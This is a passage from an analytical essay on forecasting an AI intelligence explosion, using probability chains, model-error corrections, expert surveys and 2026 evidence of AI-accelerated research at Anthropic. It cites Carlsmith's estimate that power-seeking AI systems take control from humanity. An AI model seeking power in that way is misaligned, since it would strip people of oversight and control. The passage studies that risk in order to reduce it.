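The researcher can use that kind of detail by breaking the scenario into a chain of steps. She lists what would have to happen, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. She did this with the feedback-loop model when she put 70 per cent on full automation before asking about r, but the method also works without a model.

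The best-known example in AI is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith gave 65 per cent to it being possible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at an affordable cost, 80 per cent to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. He gave 65 per cent to some of these systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40 per cent to this growing until humanity had lost control, and 95 per cent to that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these estimates gives about 5 per cent. Because the estimates are separate, a critic can object to a specific one. Someone who doubled only the 40 per cent for the difficulty of safety would get about 10 per cent.

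Multiplying probabilities also protects people against the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it even among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher answers, although its scenario included the suspension and added an invasion. Scenarios of an intelligence explosion carry the same risk, because details such as a named month, a particular company or a crisis between governments make the story easier to picture but less probable.

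Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes an error in the opposite direction, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest-looking probability. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and so a chance of roughly 2 per cent overall. The estimate is weak in the later stages, because a candidate who has already survived five is evidently stronger than Silver's readers assumed at the start, and his chance of surviving the sixth is probably far better than even. Trump's victory does not by itself refute the estimate, since events with a probability of 2 per cent do happen.

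Treating the steps in a scenario as independent can produce a large error. Suppose a researcher lists seven steps towards an intelligence explosion and gives each a probability of 80 per cent (these figures are invented). The product is 21 per cent. But suppose each 80 per cent is an average over two equally likely kinds of world that she can't tell apart. Each step has a probability of 95 per cent in the world where AI research is easy to automate, and 65 per cent in the world where it is hard. The probability of all seven steps is then 70 per cent in the easy world and 5 per cent in the hard one, which averages to about 37 per cent. Multiplying the 80 per cent figures gives too low an answer because if the first few steps happen, she is probably in the easy world, where the rest are likely too.

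People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which lowers the product. They give 80 or 90 per cent to a step that should get 99, and they do this more often the more finely they divide the scenario. If the researcher had merged her seven steps into three and again given 80 per cent to each, she would have got 51 per cent for the same event. The product also leaves out other routes to the event, such as an explosion without full automation, so she has to add their probability separately.

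Davidson tested something similar on his base rates by building versions of his model in which AGI requires several achievements, one after another. These gave much lower chances of success in the early decades, but after that their annual chances were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. This is because the sequential versions did not specify how many achievements researchers had already completed, so only one might be left. A long list of requirements is therefore a reason for a low estimate only if we know that most of them are still unmet.

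The researcher cannot tell from either fallacy whether her own product is too high or too low. She can at least estimate the probability of the whole event directly before she multiplies, and treat a large gap between the two answers as a sign that one is wrong. If the product is 2 per cent and she would refuse to bet at odds close to 50 to 1 against, she should recheck the later steps first.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

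A model that gives a very low probability may be right, but it may also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote about this problem with fears in mind that experiments in particle physics might destroy the Earth. When a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

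P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given that". The report supplies only P(X | A), and the reader has to supply the rest.

Suppose a model gives an intelligence explosion a probability of 2 per cent. A researcher is 70 per cent confident in the model, and if it is wrong, her credence in an explosion is 30 per cent. Her total is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3, which is 0.014 + 0.09, or 10.4 per cent. This is about five times the model's estimate, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. If she spent a year on the model and cut its estimate from 2 per cent to 1, her total would fall only to 9.7 per cent.

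In a more extreme example from Ord and colleagues, a published report gives a one-in-a-billion probability of disaster. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

To estimate how far to trust an argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory or model is adequate if it can predict what we want to know with the precision we need, even if it isn't exactly true. To get the probability that the whole argument is sound, they multiply the probability that the theory is adequate, the probability that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the probability that the calculations are correct. For the feedback loop, the theory might be Jones's account of how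 research produces growth, and the model a version of it with a fixed stock of chips and particular measures of research input. If the researcher gives the theory 80 per cent, the model 90 per cent and the calculations 97 per cent, she gets about 70 per cent, the figure in the example.

Error rates in other work suggest that her 97 per cent for the calculations is not too low. Errors in the doses on hospital drug charts affect 1 to 2 per cent of administrations, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results. Ord and colleagues also use the retraction rate of journal papers as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, and cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. These figures come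 from established fields, where other people can often check the answer against observations. The feedback-loop model describes a situation that has never existed, so most of the doubt should be about the theory and the model.

Whether a model is adequate also depends on the question. Ord argues that a model that leaves out how long each round of improvement takes will make growth to infinity look too easy. The same model could still give a good answer about whether progress will triple in speed for a year or two. Correcting the model lowers the probability of the most extreme outcome, so allowing for model error does not always make dramatic scenarios more likely.

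The formula pulls an estimate towards the credence the researcher would hold if the model were wrong, so it raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. With the same trust in the model and the same fallback of 30 per cent, a model's estimate of 80 per cent would fall to 65. Ord and colleagues say the correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. That is true with an error rate of one in a thousand, since an estimate of 10 per cent would hardly move. But when the chance of error is 30 per cent, the correction matters for almost the whole range of estimates.

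The fallback is the weakest part of the method, because it is the number with the least behind it. If the researcher keeps the 2 per cent model and her 70 per cent trust in it, then moving the fallback from 0 to 100 per cent moves the total from 1.4 to 31.4. Someone who wants a frightening answer can choose a high fallback and call it humility. (The trust she places in the model does at least limit the damage: she cannot reach 50 per cent this way.)

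Her judgement of the model's reliability could itself be mistaken, as could her judgement of that judgement, and so on without end. Ord and colleagues accept that some chance of error always remains, but note that a second, independent argument reduces it. Independent arguments are hard to find here because most published estimates of r start from the same equation and use overlapping data. Five such estimates that agree are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent arguments would be.

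### Surveys, interviews and forecasting panels

The researcher might look to other people's beliefs for a better-supported fallback. Several surveys on the subject now exist, but nearly all of them cover something other than an intelligence explosion in the sense she needs.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest such survey, conducted in 2023 among people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 299 were asked about an argument. It was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent put the chance that the argument was broadly correct between 41 and 60 per cent, the same range as in the 2016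 and 2022 surveys.

The argument is only that the loop *could* cause an explosion, so a person who considers one possible but unlikely can consistently call the argument correct. The survey result therefore doesn't imply an even chance of an explosion. The argument also rests on the premise that AI already does nearly all the research. Respondents to the same survey answered a more direct question about the probability of explosive technological progress after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 20 per cent for progress within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. To turn either figure into a credence about the next decade, the researcher would have to multiply it by the probability that such machines arrive in time.

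The respondents' estimates of the timing of that arrival depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others gave the chance for particular years. The first wording produced a midpoint 17 years away, and the second produced one 34 years away. A difference this large suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and worked one out on the spot.

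METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, covers an event closer to the one the researcher has in mind. It surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments about world events. The main question was how likely it is that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute (a measure that combines additional computing power with better algorithms) will grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean AI progress running at three times its former speed for two years. The specialists' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

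METR also asked what probability the forecasters would give if AI systems had by then surpassed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the specialists' median barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The specialists may already have expected such systems, or a median of eight answers may be too noisy to interpret. METR calls the results suggestive and warns that some of the aggregates are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The event is also milder than many people's idea of an explosion, and a boom in spending on chips could in principle contribute to it without any feedback from AI.

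The groups differed far more over the consequences of AI progress than over its speed. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent and the specialists' was above 18 per cent. The gap did not close even when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress. The specialists mostly thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, whereas the superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to hold back the effects.

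*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, on a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming that it does, a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives an unconditional probability of very roughly 20 per cent by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047, so they are not always more sceptical than the experts.

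When a survey asks experts what a panel will conclude, their answers can be mistaken for probabilities of the event itself. In an earlier round the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a probability of 23 per cent, that 90 per cent of the panel would recognize it if it came, and that 20 per cent would call progress rapid even if it were not. The right answer to the survey's question is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. The institute corrected its wording, explaining that it asks such questions because it can later score the answers. We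 still can't tell which question the respondents thought they were answering, so the 23 per cent is not much use as a measure of their credence in rapid progress.

### Track records and who counts as an expert

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked, and AI systems have improved on tests faster than the median expert expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. A new model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though a comment on the post points out that this was five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. In the spring of 2026 the median expert forecast that by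 December the best system would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had ended.

The first forecast was clearly too low, and the second may prove to be. The institute had earlier found that forecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. This is a reason to raise the panel's forecasts of test scores, but it is weaker evidence about an explosion, because someone can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that a shortage of computing power will stop the feedback loop. The superforecasters' reputation is also limited evidence here. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding paper, cites evidence that their accuracy persisted over several years of geopolitical forecasting, but those questions had frequent precedents and quick answers,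 and nobody has a track record on events that happen at most once.

Selection is a further problem. People who study intelligence explosions for a living usually began because they found the idea plausible, while those who found it silly chose other work. METR chose its specialists for their technical research or their experience in forecasting AI progress, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 accepted. They had found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, and seven through searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. The interviewers looked for dissenters, but 157 of the people they invited declined or never replied.

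The interviewees also described how the selection works. Company researchers said that convinced believers tend to leave universities for the leading companies, where management encourages discussion of the subject. One academic said that anyone who raises it in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers have seen more of the newest systems than academics have, but they also have more to gain from hype and less to lose by taking the idea seriously. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. The study reports no probabilities, so the researcher can learn from it why people disagree but not by how much.

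### What lasting disagreement implies

In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay about when AI will transform the world, Ord argues against picking the camp that seems most sensible and adopting its number. Well-informed people have looked at the same evidence for years and still disagree, so he says the correct response is a broad distribution over the possible dates. A person who insists on a narrow range must believe that equally capable people who disagree have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly, when between equals that happens about half the time.

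Ord adds that the leading figures are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for predicting early dates, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years away. He suggests that averaging the distributions of three prominent forecasters whose medians are far apart would be a reasonable approach.

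Dates can spread out along a calendar, but an intelligence explosion by a given year either happens or does not, so for that claim the average is a single number. Suppose three people whom the researcher respects equally give it 2, 20 and 70 per cent. Their mean is 31 per cent and their median is 20. The disagreement is a good reason for her not to end up at 2 or at 70, but it doesn't settle which kind of average to take, and with answers so far apart the choice matters. (Whether she should hold one number at all, instead of a range, is a separate question about unreliable probabilities.)

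The argument also assumes that the people who disagree are about equally reliable and have independent grounds for their views, which may not be true. If ten forecasters have all read the same two models, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the models. If one camp has overlooked something specific, such as the effect of a fixed stock of chips, the researcher can reasonably give its view less weight. Some of the disagreement may be about what is being forecast, since one person may have a threefold acceleration in mind and another a hundredfold one. She should find out why people disagree before she averages their estimates. Considerable disagreement remains after that, and I think Ord's argument is persuasive against anyone who is nearly certain either way.

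With those cautions, other people's forecasts can supply the fallback estimate that the error formula lacked. The researcher calculated 32 per cent from the feedback loop. If she is 70 per cent confident in that calculation and would otherwise use roughly the 20 per cent forecast by METR's specialists, her credence is 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 28 per cent. This is too close to her original 30 per cent to justify a change. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because METR asked about a milder event with an earlier deadline, and the specialists probably knew the same models that she is trying to correct for.

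## Revising the estimate on indirect evidence

The researcher uses a likelihood ratio to decide how far an indirect observation, such as a rise in automation at AI companies, should move her credence. She estimates how probable the observation would be if an explosion were coming and how probable it would be if none were, then divides the first by the second. If the observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and her credence should stay the same, however impressive it looks.

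Suppose a test came out positive 80 per cent of the time when an explosion was coming and 20 per cent of the time when none was. Out of a hundred situations in which a credence of 30 per cent is right, 30 lead to an explosion, and 24 of these test positive. Of the other 70, 14 also test positive. A positive result is therefore correct in 24 cases out of 38, and her credence should rise to about 63 per cent. After a negative result, an explosion follows in 6 cases out of 62, so her credence should fall to about 10 per cent.

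The arithmetic is quicker with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Her odds start at 3 to 7. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which changes her odds to 12 to 7. A negative result has a ratio of 1/4, which changes them to 3 to 28 instead.

Before she takes the test, she has a 38 per cent chance of ending with a credence of 63 per cent and a 62 per cent chance of ending with 10 per cent, which averages to the 30 per cent she started with. Whatever the evidence, the average credence she expects to have after seeing it should equal her credence now, so if she is sure that next year's data will raise her credence, she should raise it now.

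Real indicators have no known error rates, because there are no past explosions to check them against. She has to work out what each hypothesis predicts, preferably before she sees the figure. "No explosion" covers very different worlds. AI research might be hard to automate, or AI might take it over completely and progress might still slow down for lack of computing power. The same observation can be strong evidence against one of these worlds and no evidence against the other.

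### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic rates its research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In August 2026, AI carried out 26 per cent of this research with only high-level supervision, which is AL4, where AI "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was below 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

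A rise like this is about what we should expect if AI is going to automate AI research completely within a few years. It is less likely if the research resists automation, but still possible, since the first quarter may have been the easy part. Suppose the researcher considers the rise twice as probable if full automation is coming. Her probability of full automation then goes from 70 per cent to 82. But in her feedback-loop calculation, with equal weight on the two models, automation leads to an explosion only 45 per cent of the time, so her probability of an explosion goes only from 32 per cent to 37. A likelihood ratio of 2 for automation becomes about 1.3 for an explosion, because the rise is equally probable whether automation leads to an explosion or progress fizzles out afterwards.

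The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic compiled it from internal records such as Slack messages, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Part of the rise could come from newer models rating AI's contribution more generously than older ones did.

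The share of code that AI writes, over 80 per cent at Anthropic, is weaker evidence still. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, but that doesn't make research eight times as fast. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time on a project, doing it instantly makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast (Amdahl's law). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where code reviewers could not keep up with the amount Claude wrote. We would expect a high share of AI-written code in 2026 whether the future holds an explosion or only very productive human researchers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

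Anthropic published the code figures while preparing to sell shares to the public and urging an industry-wide pause. A high figure impresses investors and makes a pause seem more urgent. These incentives don't make the figure false, but the researcher should ask how likely the company would have been to publish something equally striking if AI were contributing much less. The more likely she thinks that is, the less she should revise her estimate.

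### How fast the models are improving

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, the post with the code figures, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that only direct evidence from inside the companies can. The most relevant such evidence is how fast a company's models improve. Anthropic has set a threshold for this pace, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

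Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's public documents put the pace below this threshold. Its August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its system cards gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In September, a sceptic could reasonably point out that the speed of progress had not doubled, let alone stayed doubled.

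That argument is now much weaker. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

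The change from "not yet" to "about twice" is smaller than it sounds. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August risk report already had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Speed-ups of 1.97 and 2 are practically the same evidence, so the researcher should use the number and ignore whether it crosses the threshold. Anthropic also has an incentive to report a high figure, which attracts investors, and an incentive to keep it from exceeding 2, which would require the company to take the precautions it promised.

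To find the likelihood ratio, she needs to know how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis. Some informed people expected a much smaller speed-up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Suppose she would have put the probability of a marked acceleration by late 2026 at one half if an explosion were coming within the decade, and at one third if not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises her credence from 30 to 39 per cent.

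This assumes that METR measured a real and general acceleration, which may not be true. METR warned that the acceleration might hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices in the analysis. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

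Sceptics can also read the index as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. thezvi concedes that the public models alone allow this reading, although he always doubted it. A single jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same total improvement over a year, but after a jump progress should return to its old rate. The scores that count against a single jump come from three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October. If Anthropic releases these models, outsiders can test them and see whether the steeper line holds.

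For now outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. I trust METR to report honestly what it saw, but someone who has seen only its conclusion should revise their estimate less than someone who has seen the evidence.

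The most dramatic number in the assessment, a 12-fold gain in productivity, deserves the least weight. It is what Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated, approximately, in informal polls. If we replace 4 with 12 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the benefit is about 17 per cent for each point on the capabilities index, above the 15 per cent at which progress would keep accelerating by itself. But if the internal model scores even two points higher than the one they used, the figure drops just below 15. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. It had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, among other things. METR (2026) also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated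 answers to such questions.

The share of research that Claude leads, the share of code it writes, the staff polls and the index scores all come from one company and largely reflect one fact, that its models have become much better at programming. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a separate ratio for each. Four independent indicators with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise her estimate from 30 per cent to 68. Her 70 per cent for full automation may also already take some of this evidence into account. If she treats everything as a single piece of evidence, and lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.3 because of the doubts about METR's measurement, she arrives at about 36 per cent.

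### Why a slow start would prove little

If METR had found almost no acceleration, her credence should not have fallen far either, only from 30 per cent to 24. On the probabilities she used before, the absence of a marked acceleration has a likelihood ratio of one half divided by two thirds, or 0.75. She put the probability of a slow start at one half even in a world heading for an explosion, because most of the acceleration may come only when automation is nearly complete.

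Suppose that every research task is necessary, that AI does some of them instantly, and that people divide the rest among themselves. Research then goes at most a third faster when AI does a quarter of the tasks, twice as fast at half, ten times as fast at 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. In Tadepalli's less rigid model, extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. With unlimited computing power for automated researchers, research output can reach at most about 2 times the human level when AI does a quarter of the tasks, 6 times at half, and 370 times at 90 per cent. In both models, someone who watches AI take over the first half of the tasks sees only a tiny part of the possible acceleration.

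A laboratory where AI does half the tasks could look the same whether AI will soon do all of them or people will keep doing the last tenth for decades. The present speed of progress is very weak evidence about which will happen. Better evidence would be which tasks are left and whether AI is taking over the ones that people expected to be hard.

METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying its argument overlooked that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. The fact that AI can't yet do all the research doesn't mean that little can happen until it does.

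A fast start also doesn't prove that the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some improvements can't go very far. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use half its capacity, better programs can at most double the speed, however good AI becomes at writing them. If most of the 2026 acceleration came from easily checked work, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and not from new model architectures, it could end quite soon. Anthropic has chosen not to say what is driving the acceleration, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from easily checked work.

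### Counting the years in which nothing happens

The passage of time without an intelligence explosion is evidence against one. Suppose a colleague of the researcher gives an explosion a 40 per cent chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and a 60 per cent chance of never happening. Each year then has a 4 per cent chance. If five years pass without an explosion, 20 of the original 40 percentage points are ruled out, leaving 20 for an explosion and 60 for never. His credence in an explosion should now be 20/80, or 25 per cent. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Five years without an explosion had a probability of 1/2 if one was coming within the ten years and 1 if it was never coming, so his odds fall from 2:3 to 1:3.

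The decline starts slowly. His estimate is 37.5 per cent after one quiet year and about 6 per cent after nine. But his probability for the following year rises from 4 per cent to 4/80, or 5 per cent, after five quiet years, because each remaining year's 4 points are a larger share of the probability not yet ruled out. He can therefore consistently become more sceptical about an explosion overall while worrying more about next year.

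How much the quiet years should lower his estimate depends on when he expected the event. If he had put 30 of his 40 points in the first five years, five quiet years would leave him at 14 per cent. If he had put 30 in the last five, he would still be at 33. He therefore has to write down the dates he expects in advance. Someone who says "probably within ten years" in 2026 and again in 2031 has made two different claims. Unless new evidence justifies the second, he has ignored five years of evidence against the first.

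Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. As with Davidson's trials, a year in which companies put ten times as much computing power into automated research tests the hypothesis more severely than a year in which they barely try. A lack of reports is also evidence against an explosion only if outsiders would notice one, and Chan and colleagues warn that they might not at first. If outsiders would notice an explosion only six months after it began, five years without reports would rule out only the probability assigned to the first four and a half, and the colleague's estimate would end at 27 per cent instead of 25. A six-month delay matters far more for responding to an explosion than for estimating its probability.

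Other evidence will arrive during those years. Suppose that by 2031 no explosion has happened but AI leads nine tenths of AI research, and that he considers this share twice as probable if an explosion is still coming as if it is not. His odds then double from 1:3 to 2:3, which returns him to his original estimate of 40 per cent.

### Experiments on the bottleneck

The result of the researcher's calculation depended most on whether a shortage of computing power would stop automated research. The 2026 indicators provide little evidence about this because they come from companies whose supply of chips is still growing. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would block further progress at Anthropic within twelve months, but said that its understanding of them had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

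Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that analysts have got most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and would now learn more from experiments. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they innovate. If researchers with a tenth of the usual budget found nearly as many improvements, that would count against the compute-limited model, and if they found almost none, that would count in its favour. Randomization matters because the best researchers usually tend to get the most chips, so their success doesn't show how much the chips contributed.

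Suppose such an experiment were as reliable as the test at the start of this section, with 80 per cent true positives and 20 per cent false ones, but for the bottleneck instead of the explosion. The researcher currently gives the two models equal weight. A result that pointed to a bottleneck would raise the compute-limited model to 80 per cent and lower her calculated probability of an explosion from 32 per cent to 17. The opposite result would raise it to 46. (Whether that would be worth the cost of the experiment depends on what she would do differently.)

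A real experiment would probably be less reliable. People share ideas, so researchers with small computing budgets could benefit from the discoveries of those with large ones. Good ideas are rare, and a trial of a few months might produce too few to compare. A company might also hesitate to limit its best researchers' access to chips. Even a clean result would come from human researchers whose computing budgets differed perhaps tenfold, and the imbalance between researchers and chips in an intelligence explosion would be far larger.

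Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The bottleneck largely depends on the answer, but finding it requires frontier training runs, which only a few companies can afford. The difference between scales may be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms multiplied the efficiency of initial training by 1.5 a year in small models and by 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, that is about an eightfold gain in small models and nearly a hundredfold gain at the frontier, so a university that could test only small models would miss most of the progress.

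A third proposal is to measure how much of the past progress in software came from better training data. If most of it did, an explosion driven by better algorithms becomes less likely. Existing studies compare published models that differ in both algorithms and data, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. An experimenter could train an old and a new algorithm on both an old and a new dataset, and see which change made more difference. Much of this work would need only modest computing power, although a result from small models would again need checking at the frontier. The experiment would also not show how far AI systems can produce good data for themselves.

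Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, since even a precise measurement can be used in a wrong model. In some cases it might be better to study the research tasks and ask what prevents AI from doing them. For instance, AI may need far more examples than a person does, or be unable to keep learning on the job.

Some of the missing evidence needs no experiment, because the companies already have it. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Those figures apply only within a model that leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. For evidence on that computing power, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and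 running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory, in a standard form, so that outsiders do not have to rely on the figures a company chooses to release.

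## What work on an uncertain scenario is worth

The evidence from 2026 raised the researcher's credence from 30 per cent to about 36, but she has no reason to change her plans. If her proposals for governments would do 100 units of good in an explosion, and her reliability work would do 20 units whether or not one happens, she should write the proposals at any credence above 20 per cent. If other teams are already writing similar proposals and hers would add only 50 units, she should write them only above 40 per cent. Her credence was between 20 and 40 per cent both before and after the new evidence, so her choice depends more on whether other teams are at work than on anything METR found at Anthropic.

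Leverage is the good that a unit of work would do if a given scenario turned out to be the real one. It affects expected value as much as probability does, but people have written far less about it.

### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether people working on AI safety should prepare for roughly human-level general AI to arrive within twenty years or in the fifty years after that. Someone preparing for the earlier arrival might have to guess what the system will look like and solve the problem for that kind of system, while someone preparing for the later one can recruit people whose careers will become useful decades later.

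The value of one more unit of work on a problem X is the probability that the world will face X, times the chance that the extra unit solves it:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Cotton-Barratt made m depend on two quantities. The first, n, is how relevant present work is. People understand a problem best just before they have to solve it, so some of what they do earlier will turn out to be useless. The second, r, is the total amount of work that everyone will have done on the problem by the time the world needs a solution. He took m to be proportional to n/r, so that an extra unit does half as much when the total is twice as large. Writing S for early AI and L for late AI, and dividing one value by the other, gives

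v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

L is in the numerator of the last fraction because extra work on a problem is less useful when other people will do a lot of work on it.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied the estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that late AI would receive 10 times as much work in total. The product of these ratios is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI, the less likely scenario, was worth about three times as much as one on late AI.

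### Why an extra unit might be worth 1/r

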